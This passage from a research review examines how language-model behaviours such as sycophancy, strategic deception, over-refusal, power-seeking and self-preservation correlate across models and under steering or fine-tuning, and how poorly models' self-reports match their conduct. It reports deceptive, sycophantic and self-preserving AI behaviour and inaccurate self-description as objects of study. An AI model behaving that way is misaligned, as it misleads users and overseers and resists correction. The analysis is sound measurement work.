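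Petrova and Burden name another common cause of the scores, shared training practice, as a limitation. Developers that work hard on safety probably work on many behaviors at once. Anthropic's three models ranked first, second and fourth overall, while Mistral's three took the last three places. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Behaviors can therefore correlate across models even if a developer could train each one separately.

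*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* makes a stronger inference that has the same problem. It finds one dominant dimension of refusal and takes this to mean that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. Differences between models can't establish what happens inside any one of them. Subtracting each developer's average from its own models' scores would show whether the behaviors still correlate among models with similar training. The estimated correlations would be imprecise, however, because there are only 24 models from nine developers, three of which contributed a single model.

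### Sycophancy and deception in the same data

The published loadings limit how different sycophancy and deception can be in this pool. Each loading is a behavior's correlation with the first component. For two behaviors with loadings *a* and *b*, the correlation between them lies within

$$ab\;\pm\;\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Sycophancy loads 0.885 on the general factor and strategic deception 0.963, so the correlation between them is at least 0.73. It is at most 0.925, because the pair is not among the five strongest correlations that Petrova and Burden list. If it were 0.85, the middle of the range that the loadings alone allow, one score would predict the other with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. The two scores in a profile would then rank these 24 models in much the same order, although an individual model's position could still differ noticeably between the two rankings.

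The first component leaves 22% of the variance in sycophancy scores and 7% of the variance in strategic deception scores unexplained. Some of that must be noise. Sycophancy could have a modest component of its own, but little variance remains for a separate strategic deception trait to explain.

The general factor may also reflect similarities between the tests rather than the traits, which would make it a method factor. In the sycophancy scenario, a user keeps pressing for approval. In a published scenario on boundary erosion, a user moves step by step from asking for password advice to asking for help breaking into someone else's account. A model scores well on both by holding its position against a persistent user. If many of the deception scenarios work the same way, the general factor may partly measure resistance to pressure. The weak loadings for prefill attacks and the kill-switch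 question, which rely less on persuasion, fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

Older results suggest that resistance to sycophancy doesn't always accompany other good conduct. Ren and colleagues found that it correlated at −0.67 with capability, so the more capable chat models of the time were more sycophantic. If the loading of 0.885 and the capability correlation of 0.72 in Petrova and Burden's data held for the same models, the formula above would put the correlation between resistance to sycophancy and capability at 0.31 or more. The two studies used different tests, which could account for some of the change. But if developers began training against sycophancy between the two studies, its place in the general factor would reflect their recent choices more than a fixed link between the behaviors.

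Petrova and Burden have released scores for individual scenarios, so anyone can check whether sycophancy has a stable component separate from the general factor. An analyst would randomly split the sycophancy scenarios into two halves, compute the general factor from the other 36 behaviors, remove that factor from each half's scores, and correlate what remains. A clear positive correlation would mean that the models differ consistently in sycophancy beyond what the general factor explains, whereas a correlation near zero would suggest that the unexplained 22% is mostly noise.

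## Self-report questionnaires written for language models

Petrova and Burden's general factor depends on a judge's ratings. A questionnaire doesn't need a judge, because the models rate themselves, and a five-point answer scale doesn't need a pass/fail cutoff. But questionnaire factors describe models' self-reports, which may differ from their behavior.

Researchers have mostly given language models personality tests written for people, such as inventories of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). If the scores fail to predict behavior, human traits may not fit language models, or the models' self-reports may be uninformative. To separate these explanations, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about behaviors that vary among language models,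 such as sycophantic agreement, over-refusal and unrequested disclaimers.

Of these items, 240 are statements such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", which a model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other 60 describe a scenario and offer four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras factor-analyzed the 240 statements, kept the 100 that loaded clearly on a single factor, and reported five factors:

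| Factor | Items | A high score describes a model that | Range of model scores | Cronbach's alpha | Congruence between halves of the runs | Lowest congruence with one developer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapts and engages | 1.49–3.79 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.893 |
| Deference | 26 | stays in scope, withholds judgment | 1.01–1.98 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Guardedness | 16 | is cautious, refuses unclear requests | 2.77–4.67 | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.806 |
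| Boldness | 10 | is original and opinionated | 2.12–4.44 | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.839 |
| Verbosity | 19 | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 1.81–4.35 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.611 |

The main analysis treated each run as a separate row, weighted so that every model counted equally. Averaging each model's runs first gave almost the same factors, with congruence of at least 0.990. Neither analysis converted answers to pass or fail, so binary scoring can't have produced the five factors.

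The ends of the five-point scale could still have affected the deference factor. Every model scored below 2 on it, because nearly all of them agreed with statements that count against deference, such as one about acknowledging errors directly. Bernstein's check, which compares average scores across factors, would flag this factor. Its statements may group together partly because their scores are all near the same end of the scale.

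### Why five factors

Contreras had planned to choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which suggested 19. He set that result aside because it was dominated by small factors with at most three high-loading items each, which he attributed to method effects. He then compared solutions with five to nine factors. The five-factor solution kept the most items, replicated best and was easy to interpret. In a version with only the four strongest items per factor, it had a CFI of 0.864, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the others.

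Rejecting 19 factors was reasonable because repeated runs of one model give nearly the same answers, so 375 runs from 25 models contain far less independent information than 375 models would. For 240 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is about 3.2 with 375 independent rows and about 17 with only 25 rows. A comparison that treated the runs as independent would therefore have set the threshold too low and kept far too many factors.

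The choice of five factors is harder to defend because five was the smallest number he tried. Five worked better than six in his comparison, but three or four might have worked as well.

The five-factor model also fit the second half of the runs poorly. Even when every item could load on every factor, the CFI was 0.646, below the 0.90 minimum Contreras had set in advance. He notes that CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor rises, and a stricter model with 30 items reached 0.813. He therefore relied on replication to support the factors.

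### Replication with the same 25 models

The two halves of the data contain different runs of the same 25 models. Factor scores from the two halves correlate at 0.965 or more, so the second half largely repeats the first. High congruence between the halves shows that the models answer consistently, but not that another 25 models would produce the same factors.

If each model gave arbitrary answers to the 240 statements, unrelated from one statement to the next, but repeated them exactly on every run, both halves would yield identical factors, with a congruence of 1. Cronbach's alpha would also be high, because with only 25 models some statements would correlate by chance, and selecting items by their loadings would pick out those statements. By a rough calculation, the 29 statements most closely tied to the largest component would have an alpha of about 0.91, and computing it on new runs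 would give the same value.

The real responsiveness items have an alpha of 0.972, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.55. That is twice the 0.27 that selection alone would give in the extreme case, so the items have something in common beyond the effect of selection. But an alpha above 0.9 is weaker evidence of this here than it would be in a test with hundreds of respondents.

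Dropping one developer's models at a time is a better test because it changes the pool of models. In 13 of 17 refits, every factor kept a congruence of at least 0.90, but most of those refits removed only one of the 25 models. Without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611. One of the four, GPT-5.4 Nano, rated itself 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than average and accounts for about 58% of the variance in verbosity scores. The verbosity factor may largely reflect how that one model differs from the other 24.

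Congruence can also be high by chance, because the formula doesn't subtract the average loading. If two unrelated sets of loadings both average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, their congruence will be about 0.85. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) encountered this problem in *Plausible but Not Valid*, where they asked 37 models to answer questionnaires as particular Lithuanian employees and compared the factors with those of real employees. When they repeatedly shuffled the loadings among the items of a 17-item work engagement scale, congruence still averaged 0.764. Ten models did no better than chance by this test, including one with a congruence of 0.856.

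The chance level depends on the questionnaire. On an 18-item scale of work performance, the shuffled average was only 0.365. The chance level should also be low for Contreras's factors if he computed congruence over all the items, since most items barely load on any given factor. This chance agreement therefore probably doesn't explain his congruence values above 0.95.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

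Some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a habit called acquiescence. To control for it, Contreras reverse-worded about half of the statements for each intended trait. In the final questionnaire, however, all the items on a factor are scored in the same direction. A model scores high on guardedness, boldness or verbosity by agreeing with every item, and high on responsiveness or deference by disagreeing with every item.

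This produces some odd combinations. Seven of the responsiveness items come from a set about compliance. Four describe doing what the user asks and three describe reinterpreting the request or going beyond it, yet disagreeing with any of the seven raises the score. The boldness items include one about stating things without qualifying language and one about adding reminders that individual situations differ, and agreeing with either raises the score. A model could do both on different occasions, but acquiescence is a simpler explanation for why these items load together.

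The three large correlations between factors also have the signs that acquiescence would produce: −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, −0.64 between deference and guardedness, and 0.43 between responsiveness and deference. A single habit of agreeing can't explain five separate factors, but it could account for part of every score. Contreras acknowledges that it may have inflated the reliability figures.

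An earlier version of the paper mistakenly scored items in their intended directions instead of the directions in which they loaded. For guardedness, the old scores correlated at −0.42 with the corrected ones. The reliability figures did not reveal the error because Contreras had computed them with the correct directions.

Broad answering habits also appear in questionnaires written for people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from personality to emotion regulation and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score based on its strongest dimension. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in those scores, compared with about 8% if the scores were unrelated. This scoring method favors a shared component, but that is unlikely to account for so large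 a difference.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a readiness to claim inner experiences, such as bodily sensations, and partly as a tendency to give socially desirable answers. Human ratings of six properties of the items, including these two, explained only 22% of the variation in how closely items followed the component. Contreras avoided statements about feelings, which should reduce the influence of claimed experience on his factors. Social desirability could still affect them, and it may be why every model rejected a deferential description of itself.

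### Self-reports against rated behavior

To test whether the five factors predict behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Three language models judged all the responses, except those from their own developers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Both groups rated each response on all five traits. The table shows correlations across the 25 models:

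| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges | Human ratings and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

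Self-reports correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Unreliable human ratings do not fully explain this low correlation. For guardedness, the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rated itself two standard deviations below average on guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

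The choice of requests may have hidden some of the relationship between self-reported and rated guardedness. Each model's guardedness rating covers all 20 requests, including a question about when the Roman Empire fell, which gives a model little reason to be guarded. On the four requests intended to test guardedness, the correlation with self-report was 0.35, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.62 and a median of only seven ratings per model. A larger set of borderline requests might show that models' descriptions of their own caution are partly accurate.

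Verbosity looks like an exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but GPT-5.4 Nano is again influential. It rated itself the least verbose model, and people agreed. The scores Contreras lists for individual models give a correlation of 0.35 rather than 0.40, and removing GPT-5.4 Nano reduces it to about 0.11. When he dropped one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. Self-reported verbosity was also almost uncorrelated with the number of words models wrote (0.12).

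For responsiveness, self-reports agreed better with language-model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), although both groups rated the same kind of behavior. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) before any correction for testing several factors. If it is real, language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge other models. Evaluators who checked the questionnaire only against language-model judges would have found good support for the responsiveness scores.

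Contreras also compared two kinds of self-report, rated statements and scenario items, for the same intended traits. The average correlation between their scores was −0.067. A trait should appear in both formats, so this suggests that the factors are partly specific to rating statements. But scoring could also explain the low correlation. If he reverse-scored the statements as originally intended, a model that agreed with opposite statements would get a middling score on every trait, and those scores would be unlikely to correlate with anything.

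Questionnaires written for humans have had similar problems. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable, but models with higher sexism or racism scores tended to show less bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighborhoods.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

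Questions about a specific behavior can predict it better than questions about broad traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad traits predict specific actions only weakly even in people. They used questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions toward it. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious.

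They tested 11 models on four tasks, under 54 conditions that varied settings such as the temperature (the randomness of a model's output) and the system prompt. In some tests the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and in others they were in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behavior:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
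|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three tasks, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. In separate conversations, most of the correlation remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers, whether or not the conversations were separate.

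Models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (correlation 0.59), but their behavior was not (−0.02), which suggests that the questions influenced the behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tend to adopt it for the rest of the conversation. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship between answers and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations.

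These results are compatible with those of Contreras, because Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether one model's behavior changes with its self-report, whereas Contreras compared different models. Every model could refuse more under the settings in which it reports more caution, even if the models that report the most caution refuse the least. Behavioral profiles are used to compare models, so they need the between-model evidence that Contreras looked for.

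A direct test would ask models specific questions, observe the matching behavior in separate conversations, and compare many models. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 situations in which a user asks for advice, and people checked that each situation matched its statement. They compared self-reports with behavior only in situations where people disagreed about the best choice, so that an obvious right answer couldn't explain a mismatch.

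All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive choice more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked in behavior. Self-reports and behavior therefore disagreed even when the questions closely matched the behavior, at least for advice. But advice is an imperfect measure of a model's own conduct, since a model could tell a user to book a trip on impulse and still carry out its own tasks cautiously.

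## Changing one trait and measuring the others

Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor and Contreras's five self-report factors both come from comparing finished models, which differ in size, training data and developer. An experimenter can instead raise one trait in a single model and measure the others. The rest of the model's training stays the same, so if the other traits change, a developer's habit of training several behaviors together can't be the reason. If raising sycophancy doesn't change deception, the two are separable in that model, even if they correlate at 0.9 across models.

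This reasoning needs no correlation coefficient or factor count, but it does need scores that can reflect small changes. In the earlier six-item example, further training might make a model that refuses only the blunt requests slightly stricter, so that it refuses the stories too. Its scores would stay at 100% on blunt requests and 0% on jailbreaks. "Resistance to fictional framing" would seem to be the only trait that rose, although the training changed only strictness.

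Graded scores can hide effects in the same way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three modes of sycophancy on several judged scores. Failure to correct the user, avoidance of conflict and capitulation scored between 0.93 and 1.00 in every mode. Only flattery varied much, from 0.52 to 0.82. Without the flattery score, the three modes would have looked almost the same.

Cognitive scientists use a stricter standard, double dissociation, in which each of two processes can change without the other. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies it to language models. With pass/fail scores, even this standard can mislead if the two interventions push in opposite directions. For example, making the model above stricter changes only its response to stories, while making it laxer changes only its response to blunt requests. The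 evidence is better when two interventions push in the same direction from the same starting point and change different scores.

### Raising 24 traits, one at a time

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment of this kind. It covers 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, agreeableness and claiming to be sentient, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before its training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

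Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in up to four ways. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to show the trait, or put eight example answers demonstrating it in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models to imitate 50 such answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward responses that a judge scored high on the trait. They didn't use every method on every model, which left 240 runs, and they dropped 24 of those because the target trait had barely risen.

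The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored each response from 0 to 100. To counter the compression at the ends of this scale, Hunter and colleagues converted each score *s* to log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s+0.5}{100.5-s}$$

After the conversion, a rise from 94 to 99 counts 7.6 times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. The conversion also magnifies small inconsistencies in judging near the ends of the scale, since the step from 99 to 100 counts as much as the step from 50 to 75. The researchers averaged the converted scores over at least 100 questions per trait and divided by the standard deviation for single questions, so all the changes below are in standard deviations. A second judge ranked 1,200 of the responses in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92), which limits how much the choice of judge could affect the results.

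When one trait changed, the others changed by about a quarter as much. Across 237 runs, including 21 that lowered a trait, the median ratio was 0.27. Some of this spillover is unsurprising, because traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap in meaning. The ratio also measures only the size of each change, not its direction, so random error increases it.

Some of the spillover has nothing to do with the target trait. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on neutral answers, meant to demonstrate no particular trait, traits still changed. Qwen3.5-9B's concern for the user fell by 0.34 after this neutral training, and by 0.99 on average after fine-tuning for other traits. They call such target-independent change drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, it pointed strongly toward the base version, as if any further training removed part of the assistant's character. To link two traits,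 an experimenter therefore has to show that raising the first changes the second by more than drift would. This is hard to show because predictions from drift alone correlated at 0.58 with the actual fine-tuning effects.

Those effects were similar across the three models. Their tables of fine-tuning spillover had an average pairwise correlation of 0.69, and results from two models predicted the third's spillover with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that some traits are linked in more than one model, but two of the three are versions of the same model, and all three learned from the same demonstrations. An answer written to show cooperation may also show a readiness to go along with anything, and every model trained on it could pick up both. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate such cues in the data from links inside the models.

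When an experimenter raises one trait, how much another trait changes (the spillover) also depends on the method. On the same models, spillover from fine-tuning correlated at 0.58 with spillover from system prompts and at 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning, so two traits that move together under one method may move separately under another.

The effects were also largely one-way. Fine-tuning a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across pairs of traits, the effects of fine-tuning in the two directions had a correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Drift accounts for some of this asymmetry, because it shifts some traits more than others whatever the target. Factor analysis can't represent one-way effects, because it relies on correlations, which are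 the same in both directions. Such effects matter in practice, since fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

### Three factors among altered copies

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, using the altered versions of each model as if they were test-takers. They had between 73 and 89 versions per model and kept the 19 traits that correspond most closely to concepts in human psychology. Three factors accounted for about half the variance:

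| Factor | Highest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68 |
| 3 | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Sycophancy falls under the first factor, along with power-seeking and an inflated self-image, although one might expect a sycophantic model to be mainly overly agreeable. Pass/fail scoring can't have produced these factors, because the analysis never converted the ratings to pass or fail.

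The factors also replicated well. Congruence between each model's factors and those of the other two was at least 0.92, whereas congruence in shuffled data exceeded 0.58 only 5% of the time. The number of factors is less certain. Parallel analysis supported three factors in both versions of Qwen3.5-9B and four in Nemotron, but one or two when the analysis included only the runs in which fine-tuning raised a trait (14 to 18 per model).

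The altered copies are not independent, because they all start from the same model and up to four of them target the same trait. The thresholds from parallel analysis are therefore too low, as they were for Contreras's repeated runs. For 19 unrelated traits, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is about 2.0 with 89 independent rows and about 3.1 with 24, one for each target trait. The effective number of rows is between 24 and 89, since different methods have different side effects. This makes the third factor less secure than the published count suggests.

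The experimenters also decided how the copies would differ. If they had added five more varieties of power-seeking to the list of targets, more of the copies would have differed in power-seeking, and the first factor would probably have been larger. Among released models, the differences come from what developers chose to train and what their training data contained. The three factors describe which traits move together when researchers change them one at a time. A single factor could still dominate the differences among released models. The rotation that Hunter and colleagues used also keeps factors uncorrelated, so the analysis can't show how closely the three are related.

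### Agreement and praise inside a model

Prompts and demonstrations carry many cues at once. Steering is a narrower intervention that alters a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used steering to test whether three behaviors can change separately. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though the model reliably gives the right answer when asked neutrally. Genuine agreement is accepting a true claim. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as calling a mathematics professor brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

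For each behavior, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations at one layer of the model over responses that showed the behavior, and subtracted the average over responses that did not. The difference is a direction *w*, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{present}}-\bar h_{\text{absent}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha w$$

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, and four other models showed the same general pattern. Steering tests on three models gave these average changes across layers, in percentage points:

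| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Change in the more affected of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
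| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Praise and agreement separated cleanly in both Qwen models, but the separation in Llama was only relative. Steering praise in Llama changed one of the agreement behaviors by 7.9 points on average, slightly more than steering with either agreement direction changed the behavior it targeted.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than it looks in the table. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues pushed sycophantic agreement (with false claims) up and genuine agreement (with true claims) down. A single tendency to agree could produce the same results, because from that starting point raising it could only add agreement with false claims, and lowering it could only remove agreement with true ones.

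A harder test on Qwen3-30B avoids most of this problem. It used questions from TruthfulQA, on which the unsteered model endorsed false claims in 49.8% of its responses and true ones in 6.2%. Steering the model toward sycophantic agreement raised its endorsement of false claims by 2.9 points and of true claims by 0.1. Steering it toward genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. Both interventions increased agreement from the same baseline, but a single tendency to agree would not explain why they mainly affected different scores. The effects were small, however, and came from one layer of one model.

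The tests of praise were less realistic. To measure it, Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and used a classifier to rate the adjective. On TruthfulQA, steering praise hardly changed either kind of agreement, but the dataset contains no praise, so the result doesn't show that the steering was changing praise during the test. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that a natural benchmark for flattery would provide stronger evidence.

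Whether two traits can be changed separately can also depend on the model. Baez and colleagues distinguished factual sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer under pushback, from opinion sycophancy, where it gives up a neutral stance and adopts the user's view. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering directions for the two behaviors were closely aligned (cosine 0.84), and each changed both behaviors about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with each behavior's own direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while steering with the other behavior's direction changed them by only 11 and 19. A developer might therefore be able to treat the two behaviors separately in Llama but not in Gemma. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that remaining differences between the sets of conversations could account for some of the contrast.

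### Steering and ordinary behavior

A direction can change a behavior without being what normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the internal connections that best reconstructed the refusal direction removed the model's preference for refusing. Restoring only the component along that direction recovered 94% of the lost signal.

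Sycophancy was more diffuse. Steering along one direction gave strong control, cutting the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then ran the model under paired instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for the opposite. Copying only the component along the sycophancy direction from the second run into the first removed about 30% of the difference the instructions had made. Copying everything except that component removed 49%, and copying the full set of activations at that layer removed 81%. The refusal and sycophancy tests differ too much to compare 94% with 30% directly. But the sycophancy result shows that most of the ordinary behavior can depend on activity outside the steered direction, and that activity may also affect other traits. The study traced the two behaviors separately, so it doesn't show whether changing one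 leaves the other alone.

The angle between two directions is also a poor guide to whether the behaviors are separate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy by steering with persona directions extracted without sycophancy in mind. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), personas associated with doubt and scrutiny achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction that a purpose-built direction achieved, although their directions were largely independent of it geometrically. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore have much the same effect on behavior. Similar directions are also only suggestive evidence that two behaviors are linked. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, found that sycophancy's direction was closest to extraversion's, but they had not yet tested whether changing extraversion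 changes sycophancy.

When researchers measure a wider range of behaviors, they usually find that changing one trait changes others too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered refusal, bias and hallucination in three small models and checked many other safety behaviors. Improving one behavior often changed others substantially, and the size of the changes depended on the method and the model. Such side effects don't prove that two traits are inseparable, because a more precise intervention might avoid them. A successful separation is therefore more informative than a failed one, provided that the score that stayed the same could have changed.

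### From one model to many

Separability inside a model says little about how strongly two traits correlate across models. Suppose a model's resistance to flattery is $s+u$ and its resistance to false claims is $s+v$. Here *s* is the developer's general effort against sycophancy, and *u* and *v* are the results of work on each behavior alone. If the three parts are unrelated and *u* and *v* vary equally, the correlation across models is

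$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(u)}$$

If general effort has four times the variance of the specific work, the two behaviors have a correlation of 0.8, even though any developer could change *u* alone. An evaluator could then predict one behavior from the other fairly well. If developers began to target flattery separately, the correlation would fall without any change in how models work.

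Training can also change two traits together even when they show little correlation across finished models. Suppose any training that raises refusal by one unit also raises hedging by half a unit. If the models started with very different and unrelated levels of the two traits, their final levels will barely correlate.

Results about a trait also carry over from one study to another only if researchers mean the same thing by its name. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviors by whether a model defers to a user's position or flatters the user personally, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. Open agreement with false factual claims appeared in 44 papers, open praise of a user's abilities or character in 12, and subtler deference to those qualities in one. In a survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy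 is a significant problem, but individual experts disagreed widely about which of 24 behaviors count as sycophancy. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, which tests social validation and framing in advice, ranks it the least. One model's reversal is weak evidence that these are two traits, since the benchmarks also differ in their prompts and scoring. But it suggests that the separation Vennemeyer and colleagues found inside models may also appear in comparisons between released models.

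Testing that would require measuring both excessive praise and agreement with false claims in the same large set of models. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures the first, and reports excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses to moral reasoning tasks and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Researchers could add rates of agreement with false claims for a few dozen models and see how closely the two behaviors correlate across developers. They could then train a copy of each open model only to praise less, and check whether its rate of agreement also changes.
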